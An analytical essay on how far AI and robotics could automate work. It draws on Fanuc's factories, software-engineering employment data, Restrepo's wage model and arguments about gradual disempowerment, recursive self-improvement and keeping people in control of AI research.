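The Japanese company Fanuc, which makes industrial robots, has automated much more of its production. FANUC's *Integrated Report 2025* (2025) records that in 1980 the company began machining parts at night without staff. Since 2002, its robot cells have been able to run for 720 hours (30 days) with nobody present. IFR's *FANUC produces 750,000th robot*, an older announcement, put production at about 8,000 robots a month, in factories that use thousands of Fanuc's own robots. In roughly a month, those factories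 could produce as many robots as they use. Robot assembly would not hold back the production loop, although the factories also need machine tools, materials and people.

The people who remain at Fanuc mainly design systems, program robots, do preventive maintenance and supervise, according to the trade magazine Industrial Automation India. Fanuc also has more than 280 service locations worldwide to keep its customers' machines running. Its planned site in Michigan is expected to create 225 jobs (Moore, 2026, *FANUC Invests $90 Million to Expand U.S. Robot Manufacturing Capacity*).

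Fanuc's history fits Lee's prediction that the last part of the work will stay human for a long time. The company could run its machines unattended overnight more than 40 years ago, and it still needs people to maintain them. But for most of that time, as Binder notes, industrial robots could not see or think, so engineers had to program every movement in advance. Such robots could not have diagnosed an unfamiliar fault, so their record is weak evidence about whether robots controlled by much better AI could.

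## Organisations, law and the work between tasks

Even if AI could do every task on a company's list, from writing contracts to testing the product, the company might still need people for work that isn't on the list. For example, someone has to notice that a salesperson has promised a customer a feature that the engineers dropped last week. An AI might handle the sales and engineering conversations well but never connect them.

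Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, expects people to keep this kind of work even if AI takes over every task. In a September 2026 note on Anthropic's Automation Index, he calls it "interstitial", meaning it lies between tasks and is essential but hard to specify.

### From delegating a task to faster progress

The index showed Claude leading about a quarter of Anthropic's research work, and some readers took this as a sign of an approaching intelligence explosion. Narayanan replies that there are several steps in between, and that none of them guarantees the next:

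1. A researcher delegates a task to AI but still supervises it and checks the result. In a 2025 survey of its staff, Anthropic found that most used Claude often but could "fully delegate" at most a fifth of their work.
2. AI automates the task, so nobody needs to check it.
3. AI automates the whole process, including the choice of question and the handovers between tasks.
4. The field makes faster progress, which is more than producing more code and papers.

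Fully autonomous self-improvement and an intelligence explosion would be further steps still.

Narayanan doubts the fourth step because individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has, by most measures, slowed. AI could make this worse if researchers who use the same few models end up with similar ideas. He thinks it is too early to tell whether this will happen at AI companies. METR's finding that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast suggests that at least some of the extra work there becomes progress.

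Against the third step, he argues that AI can take over anything people understand well enough to specify as a task, which leaves people with the rest. But machine learning has succeeded largely at things nobody could specify. Programmers never managed to write rules for recognising a face, yet models learned to do it from examples. The argument is stronger if it is about data, because when someone spots a conflict between two conversations and fixes it over coffee, there is often no record for a model to learn from. However, an AI with access to all of a company's messages could compare far more conversations than any employee hears.

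### What happened to software engineers

Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, use software as a test case because AI is most advanced there and few laws restrict its use. They describe the work as a sandwich with three layers: deciding what to build, writing it, and delivering it, which includes testing it and answering for it when it fails. AI has reduced the work in the middle layer, but people still do most of the other two, and both require a deep understanding of the software and the business.

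Writing code is only part of a software developer's job. Studies from before coding agents found that it took between 9% and 61% of developers' time, so by Amdahl's law instant coding would make developers between 1.1 and 2.6 times as fast. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research on 100,000 developers who use the code-sharing site GitHub. AI agents led them to write eight times as many lines of code but release only 30% more software. If coding used to take 26% of their time, Amdahl's law gives the same 30% increase when coding becomes eight times as fast, and only 36% when it becomes instant.

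Kwa's much higher estimate of the gain at Anthropic assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, which may not be true on GitHub. A count of releases also does not measure any increase in how much each release contains.

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026, comparing early adopters of AI tools with firms that adopted them later or not at all. Coding agents led firms to write 30% more lines of code. This increase is far below the GitHub figure, probably in part because many engineers at firms with agents don't use them much. The number of finished pieces of work did not rise significantly, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. Reviews took longer, and more of the code needed revision.

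These results show a bottleneck, but only part of it is work between tasks. Code review is itself a task, and AI already does some of it at Anthropic. In one dataset that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, developers save only 44% of the code that agents write, and code written with little supervision introduces security holes at nine times the human rate. Better AI could fix both problems. AI's limited abilities seem to be much of the reason for the bottleneck here, although Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the outer layers resist automation for other reasons.

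The jobs data support them better, at least for experienced engineers. International Business Times' *How Many US Programmer Jobs Has AI Replaced in 2026?* (2026) reports that Indeed's index of US software job postings rose from 61 in May 2025 to 78 in October 2026, though it had peaked at 234 in 2022. Senior roles made up 71% of the growth in the year to May 2026, according to *AI viết mã ngày càng giỏi* (2026), on the Vietnamese news site VietNamNet. But employment of developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by about 20% since 2024.

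Chen and Stratton found no significant change in employment at firms that adopted agents. They can rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in total staff, but they can't rule out a fall of up to 13.8% in the number of engineers. Economists at the US Federal Reserve, whose work Narayanan and Kapoor cite, estimate that software employment is still growing, but about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. Over three years, that adds up to roughly 9% fewer jobs than there would have been without AI.

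Layoffs are a poor guide to how many jobs AI has replaced. US employers cited AI in 121,401 announced job cuts in the first ten months of 2026. But since March 2025, New York State has asked companies to tick a box on their mass layoff notices if AI was a cause, and by late May 2026 only one had done so. That company accounted for 46 of about 25,000 laid-off workers. In a survey of more than 1,000 executives, 21% had made large staff cuts because they expected AI to do the work, while only 2% had made large cuts because it already did.

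Narayanan and Kapoor expect demand for engineers to hold up because people buy much more software when it gets cheaper. If each developer releases 30% more software, demand needs to grow only 30% to keep everyone employed. If AI also took over most of the deciding and delivering, so that one engineer could do the work of ten, demand would have to grow tenfold. They reply that when AI learns to make one kind of decision, people move up to harder ones. That may be so, but a company might need far fewer people to make those.

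The fall in junior hiring also threatens the supply of people who can make those decisions. Senior engineers learned their judgement partly by writing simple functions and fixing small bugs, which AI now does. Sneha Puri, an economist at Indeed, warns in VietNamNet's article of a severe shortage of senior staff in ten years if companies stop hiring beginners. A shortage would make the remaining engineers more valuable, but would also give companies more reason to automate their work.

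### Why organisations change slowly

In his keynote at a machine learning conference in July 2026, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan argued that no achievement in a laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. AI models first gain an ability, companies then build products with it, and early users learn what the products are good for. Finally, organisations restructure around the technology. Narayanan expects this last stage to take decades and thinks it has hardly begun, even in software.

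He compares it with the electrification of factories. A steam-powered factory had one huge engine that drove all the machines through belts and gears. Owners first replaced the engine with electric power and changed nothing else, which didn't work well. The large gains took about 40 years. By then engineers had realised they could send power wherever they needed it and arrange the machines along an assembly line, and companies had changed how they hired and trained workers. Narayanan thinks that selling AI agents as "drop-in" replacements for workers repeats the owners' mistake.

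The comparison is imperfect because electricity could not help redesign the factory, whereas AI can draft and simulate a new workflow. However, AI can't make two department heads agree to merge their departments.

Other delays have little to do with redesign. Chen and Stratton note that a company usually gathers information about a tool, gets approval from its security and legal staff and runs a small trial before adopting it. How long this takes varies a lot between firms, which helped Chen and Stratton compare early and late adopters. Liability makes companies cautious wherever a mistake could lead to a lawsuit. Licensing rules can require a qualified person's signature even if AI did all the calculations.

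Trust takes time to build because serious failures can be rare. A medical AI that causes a disaster once in 10,000 uses has a 90% chance of completing its first 1,000 uses without one. To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than one in 10,000, a hospital would need about 30,000 consecutive uses without a disaster. At ten uses a day, that takes eight years. A hundred such hospitals pooling their records would need only a month, so the delay depends heavily on whether organisations share what they learn.

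Séb Krier, who works at Google DeepMind, argues in Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* that forecasters often confuse how fast AI models improve with how fast the economy changes. An AI company can train a better model without waiting for anyone else to change how they work. But using that model to transform an industry means dealing with courts, regulators, old computer systems and employees' habits.

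Slow adoption can also hold back the models, because training costs keep rising and customers eventually have to pay them. Krier quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, as saying he can't buy a trillion dollars' worth of computing a year in 2027, because the company would go bankrupt if its growth came just a year late. Revenue pays for more chips, so how fast an AI company can add them depends partly on how quickly its customers' legal departments approve its products.

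Krier accepts that machines could eventually trade mostly with one another. In his example, a person asks an AI for a cure for Alzheimer's disease. The AI orders a data centre from a second AI, which buys metal from a third, which orders a fusion reactor from a fourth. Machines carry out 99.9% of the economic activity, but all of it serves a human goal and has to pass through human institutions. Krier uses the example to argue against a sudden takeoff, but it is less reassuring about work, because the only person in it gives one instruction.

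### People who add something and people the law requires

An organisation may keep someone because the work would go worse without them, or because a law, a contract or its own policy requires a person. Better AI can remove the first reason but not the second.

Suppose AI writes 10,000 changes to a company's software in a year, 100 of them have serious faults, and a human reviewer catches 60 of those. The company would keep the reviewer even if no law required it. But if a later AI makes only one serious mistake in 10,000 changes, and that mistake is so subtle that the reviewer would almost certainly miss it, the company would be paying for a review that almost certainly catches nothing. It would then keep the reviewer only if a law or a customer required it.

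Narayanan and Kapoor rely on both reasons. They think AI is now so unreliable that a company would risk going out of business if it shipped critical code without understanding it. If that changes, they argue, society can still choose to hold people accountable through norms, law and policy. They compare the future engineer to a crane operator, who controls a machine that does the heavy lifting. But a crane operator can see where the load is going, while an engineer may not be able to follow what a much more capable AI is doing. The engineer would then have formal control without knowing how to use it.

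A rule that requires a person can also preserve the job without giving that person real control. Supervision is tiring, and the developer Simon Willison, whom Narayanan and Kapoor quote, is mentally exhausted by 11 a.m. from overseeing coding agents. At Anthropic, people read only a tiny fraction of the transcripts that software flags for review. VietNamNet reports that GitHub expects AI to write most of the code on its site within two years, and that people may never read much of it in full. If a law required only that a human approve each change, an employee could comply by approving every change without reading it.

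### Keeping people in AI research

In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025), who work at Meta, propose that companies build AI to do research with people instead of replacing them, which they call "co-improvement". They argue that this would be faster, because people and AI are currently good at different things, and safer, because people could steer the research at every step. They want companies to create tests and training data for skills such as choosing problems and designing experiments together with people, as companies have already done for coding.

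The case for speed rests on history. Advances such as the transformer took researchers years of effort and many dead ends, so anything that helps researchers should bring the next advance sooner. That is a good reason to give researchers better AI, but it doesn't show that a team of people and AI would beat AI working alone, and Weston and Foerster report no experiment that compares the two. They also expect AI to eventually surpass people by a large margin on every measure. After that, people would probably slow the research down, and the case for keeping them involved would rest on safety. Weston and Foerster's wish for people to be "always a necessary" part of decisions is therefore more a policy than a forecast.

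OpenAI's public statements have moved in the same direction. In 2025 the company set a goal of building a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. The Decoder (2026) reports that in June OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, instead predicted that AI would be doing a significant fraction of the research by then, "in tandem with our own researchers". In September the company said it did not know how to achieve full recursive self-improvement safely, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. OpenAI added that people still set the priorities, assess the results and decide what to deploy.

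OpenAI also wants the law to require AI companies, itself included, to publicly track their progress towards self-improvement. In its policy proposals, it supports international standards for when development should slow or stop. Narayanan thinks regulators should focus on the closed loop, in which AI develops its successors without people. He thinks this is more practical than limiting computing power.

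Dean Ball, an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, makes a similar distinction between weak and strong recursion in *Iron Makes Iron*. In weak recursion, a technology helps people make more and better versions of it, as iron tools helped smiths make iron. In strong recursion, a technology plans and builds its successor by itself. Ball would ban AI companies from handing over control in this way, but would still let them use AI as a research tool. Ball also suspects that people still specify most of the tasks behind Anthropic's faster progress.

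A company could cross that line gradually. Its staff might set a hundred research goals a month, then ten broader ones, then a single goal such as "make the next model better". People would specify the work in every case, so a useful law would have to name the decisions that people must make and give them enough time and information to decide against the AI's recommendation.

### Whether slow adoption is only a delay

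Binder thinks slow adoption can postpone an industrial explosion but not prevent it. Nobody knows whether AI that can do all human cognitive work will arrive in 2030 or 2050, and a few years of slow adoption matter little compared with that uncertainty. He expects such AI to spread more like skilled workers joining a firm than like cars or trains. A new employee can read the handbook, sit in on meetings and ask colleagues questions, so the firm doesn't have to reorganise first.

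Binder and Narayanan disagree here partly because they have different machines in mind. Binder's AI can do any remote job, including the parts missing from the job description. By definition, it could do the work between tasks, so only trust, law and people's preferences would keep people in the organisation. Narayanan describes AI that gets better at one task after another, and he grants that his framework may fail after a break with the past such as recursive self-improvement. For the AI he describes, the history of electricity is a fair guide, and a 40-year delay would matter a great deal to anyone planning a career.

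Binder's other reply is that an organisation that keeps people only as a matter of policy has to pay wages that competitors without the policy avoid. Countries face the same competition. Even if the United States and China both agreed not to build automated industry, Binder argues, they would have to stop every other country from building it, and any country that allowed it would be vastly richer within a few years.

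This seems right for weapons and for goods that can be shipped. It is less convincing for work that must be done under local law. A foreign company with a cheap AI judge can't try a case in a French court, and an importer can face the same liability rules as a local manufacturer. Competition also protects people whose work adds value, since a firm that dismisses them too early will lose customers to one that kept them.

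Adoption could go faster if old organisations didn't have to adapt. Investors have begun to talk about buying dental practices and accounting firms and rebuilding them around AI, though Narayanan and Kapoor think this may turn out to be hype. Suppose firms built around AI hold 1% of a market. They would reach half of it in under six years if their share doubled every year, but would need almost 23 years if it doubled every four.

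New firms avoid the fights over who loses a department, but they still need licences, insurance and customers who trust them. They also have to discover how to organise work around AI, which nobody knows yet. Krier gives the example of India's pharmaceutical industry, which in the 1990s got around Western companies' research bottlenecks by inventing much cheaper ways to make drugs. Changing the industry still took years of trials and dealings with regulators.

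### Signs that AI is taking over the work between tasks

The work between tasks will probably disappear first in AI research, because a single company controls the whole process, few laws restrict it and the reward is enormous. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, expects AI to automate the research from end to end. In August 2026, people were still choosing the research goals (Axios, *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*, 2026). Narayanan thinks that even if Anthropic's index began to show fully autonomous work, this might only mean that AI was completing separate tasks alone.

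The gap between code and finished software would be more informative. If releases grew nearly as fast as the amount of code, with no increase in faults, AI would have to be doing much of the deciding and delivering. A fall in demand for senior engineers while software output kept growing would be the corresponding sign in the job market. If AI instead became far better at coding over the next five years but releases rose only a little, Narayanan's view would look much stronger.

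A company could also test this directly by taking people off a project for a week and recording where the work stalled or went in a useless direction. It could repeat the test with each new model to see whether the project ran well for longer.

The questions that AI agents ask their supervisors would be useful evidence too. An agent that asks which of two products customers would prefer still needs a person's knowledge. If most questions become requests for approval, and supervisors almost always say yes, they are probably there because a rule requires them.

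## Work, wages and power once machines can do every task

If engineers eventually removed every bottleneck, machines could do all the work people do, including repairs, research judgement and the work between tasks. People would then no longer be necessary for production. Whether anyone would still pay them a living wage is a separate question, and Restrepo has the clearest model of it.

### Why machines take over the essential work

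Restrepo assigns each kind of work a computing requirement, which is the computing power needed to replace one person doing it. Computing power here includes the machines and energy needed for physical jobs. Every requirement is finite, while the total supply of computing power keeps growing.

Farming shows why machines end up doing all bottleneck work. Suppose computers did everything except farming, which people did. The rest of the economy would keep growing while the food supply stayed the same, so an additional meal would become more valuable. Eventually it would be worth more than what some of the computers were producing, and their owners would switch them to farming. People might keep farming alongside them.

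Supplementary work, such as making pottery, can escape this. The economy can grow without more pots, and the value of another pot stops rising at some point. If that value stays below the cost of the computing power needed to make one, nobody automates pottery, even though they could. Restrepo suggests that much of today's work may be like this. *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs* (Lichtenberg, 2026) presents the idea as a forecast, but Restrepo calls it only a possibility.

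Potters would keep their jobs but could not expect their pay to rise with the economy. If they charged more than the cost of the computing power that could replace them, their customers would switch to machines. The same limit applies to all workers. People who work alongside machines earn exactly the cost of the computing power their work frees, while people in supplementary work that nobody automates earn less.

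### What happens to wages as computing gets cheaper

Suppose an economy has 100 workers and two kinds of work, routine and hard, and needs both to grow. Any worker can do either. Replacing one worker takes one unit of computing power at routine work and four units at hard work. Hourly output is $40 times the square root of (routine work × hard work). These numbers and the formula stay fixed while computing power grows.

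| Units of computing power | Hourly price of one unit | Hourly wage | Hourly output | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $20 | $20 | $2,000 | 100% |
| 100 | $20 | $20 | $4,000 | 50% |
| 400 | $10 | $40 | $8,000 | 50% |
| 3,600 | $10 | $40 | $40,000 | 10% |
| 39,600 | $10 | $40 | $400,000 | 1% |

By the second row, computers do all the routine work and every worker has moved to hard work. More computing power then makes routine work plentiful, which halves the price of computing and doubles the wage. In the third row, four units of computing cost $40, the same as a worker, so computers start doing hard work too. From then on, the wage stays at $40 however much the economy grows. The price of computing also stops falling, because computers can expand both kinds of work together, so each extra unit adds the same $10 of output.

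Better algorithms would push the wage down further only if they improved computers more at hard work than at routine work. If they halved the computing power needed for both, each unit would do twice as much work and its price would double to $20. Replacing a worker at hard work would then take two units, which would still cost $40. If hard work also took just one unit, the wage would fall to $20, where it started, but no lower.

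Restrepo proves a general version of this floor. Suppose 1% of workers moved to a zone without AI and worked as people did before. They would produce as much as they used to earn. If the AI economy paid them less than that, the move would increase total output. That is impossible if markets already put everyone where they produce most, so total wages can't be lower than they were before AI. The proof covers workers as a group, but people with particular skills can still earn less than before.

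Labour's share of income tends to zero because the computing power needed to do people's work is limited, while total computing power keeps growing. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second and that all of today's computers together can perform about 10^21. Eight billion brains therefore still have far more computing power than the world's computers. If the computers' total grew 3.3-fold a year, as AI computing capacity has recently, it would match that of the brains in 9 to 13 years, and labour's share could then be at most half. This comparison is very rough, since replacing a worker may take far more or far less computing power than the worker's brain has.

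### Why Jones and Restrepo draw opposite lessons

Jones argues that people remain valuable at the weak links, where machines can't replace them. Restrepo argues that machines are certain to take the weak-link jobs, and that people are most likely to keep the jobs that growth doesn't need. Jones's premises allow for tasks that only people can ever do, whereas Restrepo assumes there are none.

An economy could go through both stages. In the example above, suppose nobody yet knows how to automate hard work when computing power reaches 10,000 units. Routine work is so plentiful that hard work pays $200 an hour. Then somebody invents a way to do hard work with four units of computing power. The wage drops from $200 to $40 because hard work is no longer scarce, while output rises from $40,000 to $104,000 an hour.

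Restrepo expects sudden drops of this kind if automation is limited by the need for new algorithms. If it is limited by computing power, he expects machines to take over gradually and wages to change smoothly. Something like the high-wage stage already exists in construction. Lichtenberg reports that workers on US data centre projects earn about $81,800 a year, 32% more than those on other building projects.

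### What the model leaves out

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) are much less certain that workers would gain. *Discussion*, their published response to Restrepo, notes that he compares full automation with an economy without automation, but people now live with partial automation. In the example, workers who have reached $40 and fall back to $20 are no worse off than before computers existed, but they have lost half their pay. Thompson and colleagues also cite research showing that wages have tended to fall when machines took over workers' most expert tasks.

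Politics could push wages below the value of people's work. The model assumes competitive markets, in which nobody has to accept less than that. Thompson and colleagues warn that the owners of AI could become so rich and powerful that they no longer have to pay people what their work is worth. The no-AI zone offers little protection if its residents need the owners' permission to set it up.

The model also takes the growth of computing power as given. Thompson and colleagues point out that annual improvement in microprocessor performance per dollar slowed from 48% in 1994–2004 to 8% in 2008–2013. They also cite a study which found that, even if automation costs halved every year, people would remain cheaper for decades for some of the work computer vision can already do. The microprocessor figures are weak evidence about AI chips, which have kept improving for longer. But slower growth in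 computing power would extend the period in which people are worth hiring because computing is too expensive.

Thompson and colleagues doubt that any amount of computing power could replace athletes, because people watch sport partly for the human struggle. They add that this need not hold back growth, since the economy can expand without more athletes.

### When comparative advantage stops protecting people

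A common argument for optimism about wages is comparative advantage. Someone who is worse than a machine at everything should still do the work at which their disadvantage is smallest, because the machine is more valuable doing other work. *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, an essay by the economics writer Noah Smith on Noahpinion, gives the example of a doctor. An hour with a human doctor is worth $200. A certain amount of computing power could provide an hour with an AI doctor worth $1,000, or do electrical engineering worth $2,000. Matching the human doctor would take a fifth of that computing power, which could otherwise do $400 worth of engineering, so the clinic should hire the human.

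The argument works only if the scarce resource is one that people don't need. Smith thinks computing power is the most likely candidate, because human brains don't run on chips. But people do need energy and land. If AI's owners could turn more energy into more AI without limit, they might outbid people for fuel and even food. Smith thinks something similar happened to Leontief's horses. Their comparative advantage was pulling things, but the city land for their stables and the time people spent caring for them became more valuable in other uses.

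There are signs of both kinds of scarcity today. The H100, an AI chip, costs more to rent than it did three years ago although newer chips are much better, as the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell discussed with Patel. Better AI models have made each chip more valuable, which fits Smith's argument. But Fortune (2026) lists grid connections, gas turbines, transformers and water among the resources in short supply, and households need those too.

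Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* makes the pessimistic case. If AI can replace workers at every task, adding AI is like adding workers, and wages fall unless machines, buildings and technology grow fast enough to keep the extra labour productive. In the long run, buildings and machines can grow along with the AI workforce, but the supply of land is fixed.

To see how large these effects could be, suppose labour makes up 60% of production costs, capital 30% and land 10%. Suppose also that each input can partly replace the others (σ = 1), and that land and technology stay fixed.

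| What grows a thousandfold | Wage, in goods generally | Land a day's wage can rent |
|---|---|---|
| Labour, including AI | falls 94% | a thousandth as much |
| Labour and capital | falls 50% | a thousandth as much |

A 50% fall after a thousandfold expansion seems manageable, and better technology could easily reverse it. The last column is more worrying, because technology that raises all output equally also raises rents as much as wages. People could afford plenty of manufactured goods but struggle to pay for anything that takes a lot of land. Farmers would have to grow much more food per hectare, as they have often done, to protect people from hunger.

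Epoch AI accepts that innovation could keep wages high for many years, but is pessimistic about the long run because of physical limits. Even 1% productivity growth a year, continued for 30,000 years, would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. When innovation runs out, scarce land and energy push wages down. In the past, wages stopped falling when they reached the cost of keeping a worker alive, because the population shrank if they went lower. With AI workers, wages would stop falling only at the cost of running an AI, which could be far less than the cost of feeding a person.

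The essay gives a one in three chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years and a two in three chance that they will within 100. The mechanism is sound, but the dates are guesses. Arguments about the limits of technology don't show how close those limits are. Binder expects there to be enough minerals for economies far larger than today's, so mineral shortages are unlikely to push wages below subsistence soon.

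Restrepo recognises that his no-AI zone fails if land or energy is scarce, because its residents would have to compete with the AI economy for them. He replies that combined income from wages and land would still rise, and that "we own these other factors just as we own labor". That is true of people as a whole, but a tenant would lose wages and pay higher rent.

Patel raises a further problem for comparative advantage. If a factory's machines communicate thousands of times faster than people do, a human at one step could slow the whole line. Trammell agrees, and notes that one low-quality step can also spoil the rest, as in Kremer's O-ring model. The factory might then do better without the worker, even at a wage of zero. This would push people towards workplaces separate from the machines or towards jobs where the customer wants a person.

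### Would people still pay for people?

Restrepo doubts that customers would insist on a human for long. He imagines an AI therapist that is available at any hour, never gets tired and knows the patient perfectly, and asks who would still choose a human. In his model, enough computing power can make up for the lack of a human touch, so the human touch only raises the amount of computing needed.

Imas, director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, thinks that for some products the person is part of what the customer buys. In one of his experiments, people bid real money for an art print and valued it much more if a person had made it than if AI had. But when the researchers said there were 500 copies, the price of the human-made print fell a lot, while the price of the AI print did not change. Buyers seem to have been paying for a connection with the artist, which an artist can offer to only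 a limited number of people.

MIT FutureTech's *What will be scarce?*, an essay by Imas, also reports that Starbucks has been rolling back automation and hiring more baristas per shop. This is weaker evidence, because Starbucks customers are comparing baristas with today's machines, not with a robot as attentive as a good barista. Imas says economists lack the data to tell which jobs people would pay to keep human. He suggests asking customers how much more they would pay if, for example, a doctor delivered a diagnosis that AI had made.

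Even a mild preference for human services could give workers most of the income in the economy. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), an essay by Trammell, imagines consumers who like machine-made goods ten times as much as human services but eventually have enough of them. Their satisfaction is

10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

where K is the amount of machine-made goods and L the amount of human services. If L stays at 1, the share of spending that goes to people is 9% when K is 1, 52% when K is 5 and 99% when K is 10. By then, another warehouse of machine-made goods adds almost nothing, so people would rather spend their money on a concert.

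Trammell doesn't expect this to happen, mainly because inventors keep finding new things for machines to make. As people got richer, they bought new goods such as cars and smartphones, and arts, entertainment and recreation make up only 1.1% of US GDP today. Wages in that sector make up less than 0.6%. An economist in Mongolia a thousand years ago might have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and spend everything else on singers. Similarly, Coca-Cola's original drink fell from over half of US soda sales in 1940 to under a fifth because companies invented other sodas, even though nobody else could sell the original.

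Time is another obstacle, because a person who spends an evening at a concert can't spend it on something else. If machines offer something far more enjoyable, people may skip the concert even if it is free. Trammell also cites Hubmer's research on the United States. It found that richer people spend a larger share of their budget on labour-intensive goods, but that labour's share of income fell as the country got richer, because companies found new uses for machines. Imas notes that economists dispute whether labour's share has fallen.

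Singers' wages could still rise even if their share of total income fell. If the economy grew a hundredfold and people spent 1% of it on human services, those services would bring in as much as the whole economy produces today, which is more than all of today's wages (about 60% of output). But if most of that money went to a few famous athletes and musicians, everybody else would need other work. Nursing, teaching and hospitality could employ far more people than concerts, so it matters more whether patients, parents and guests would insist on a human than whether audiences would.

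### When the state no longer needs its citizens

High wages would not by themselves give people influence. Binder argues that governments have had to listen to citizens because they needed them as taxpayers and soldiers. Rulers who live off oil can often ignore their people, and full automation "could make every state a petrostate". Armies would need fewer and fewer soldiers, and a small country with automated factories could field more firepower than a populous one without them. If production doubles every year, a country with a two-year head start would produce four times as many weapons as its rival.

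Kulveit and colleagues describe how dependence on people has shaped states. Governments that needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers had reason to fund schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers and soldiers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd. AI could replace these forces, as well as the taxes people pay. It could also help a government detect protest movements early, which would weaken the threat of revolt that restrains rulers who don't face elections.

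*Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) points to Norway as a counterexample to the comparison with petrostates. Norway is a democracy that invests its oil revenue in a fund that plausibly benefits most of its citizens. However, it was a democracy long before it found oil, and its government still depends on people who work and pay taxes. Norway suggests that strong institutions can survive a large income from something other than labour, but it is weaker evidence about what happens when a state doesn't need its citizens' labour at all.

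European governments would first face pressure on their revenue, the opposite of a petrostate's problem. They rely heavily on taxing wages, and automation moves income to capital, which they tax more lightly. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) estimates that if public services expand with demand, further automation of the public sector would strain budgets in the EU as a whole and in all but two member states. If foreigners owned the new machines, much of the income would escape taxation altogether. Governments would then have to tax capital more or cut services, while citizens still had their votes and most of their economic leverage.

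Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like that of Kulveit and colleagues describe only processes that reinforce one another and leave out human resistance. Societies argue about new technologies, organise against them and sometimes refuse them. Jedlička expects the biggest disruptions to come partly from people anticipating advanced AI, and they may happen before it arrives.

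A strike works only while employers need the strikers, and soldiers' refusal to obey matters only while generals need soldiers. People who expect to lose this leverage have a reason to use it early, for example to secure constitutional rights or a share in the machines. If they wait until machines can do everything, they will have to rely on votes and on officials' willingness to respect the results.

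Another critique, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, is more optimistic about dealing with the problems as they appear. It also argues that handing decisions to AI could be good for people if the AI reliably did what they wanted, since human decision-makers are often selfish or incompetent. Its author guesses that gradual disempowerment is about a tenth as likely as a catastrophe from misaligned AI or an extreme concentration of power. However, most people would lose just as much influence if a few individuals seized power as they would if they lost it gradually.

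Personal AI advisers might help citizens understand what their governments and employers were doing, but *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* argues that they would help only at the margin, because states and corporations would have AI too. Similarly, if everyone's lawyers got better, the side that could already afford more lawyers would keep its advantage.

### Is an income a role?

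If people can't live on wages, they could live on transfers or income from property. Restrepo mentions a universal income, or treating computing power as a public resource and sharing the income from it. Either could make everyone rich in a fully automated economy. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that redistribution can make people's loss of influence worse. The state would no longer need its citizens' taxes, and it could stop the payments they live on.

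Imas has the same worry about a basic income, which would leave people "at the mercy of the elected official". He sees an advantage in giving people shares instead, because shareholders have property rights and don't depend on next year's budget. But it is hard to decide which shares to hand out. Patel asks what would happen if people held stock in today's leading AI company and an unknown robotics firm took over the market. A fund with small stakes in many companies would reduce this risk, but it would still miss companies that stayed private or were foreign-owned.

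Equal shares in the machines would probably not stay equal. Suppose everyone starts with the same holding, and 99 people in 100 spend all the income from it, while the other reinvests everything and doubles their holding every two years. After 20 years, that 1% would own 91% of the machines. Trammell expects something like this, because people who never feel they have enough capital save the most. The other 99% would be no poorer than when they started, but they would have very little voting power as shareholders.

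Income from shares or transfers would not make people necessary or employable. It could give them influence only if others needed their consent, as a company needs the consent of an investor whose money it can't replace. Someone who owned one eight-billionth of the world's machines would have no such influence. Large groups of owners could vote together, as citizens can, but the vote would matter only if courts and police enforced the result, and machines might be doing that work too by then.

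Restrepo notes that work has also made people feel that others would miss them if they stopped. He writes that the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working today, but that in his automated economy "we would not be missed". Thompson and colleagues add that people whose basic needs are met often want work that lets them create or learn, and that full automation could take this away unless AI provided something to replace it. People could still raise children, play music and look after their friends, and those around them would miss them if they stopped. These roles would be useful in the ordinary sense, but they would give people no bargaining power with the owners of the machines.
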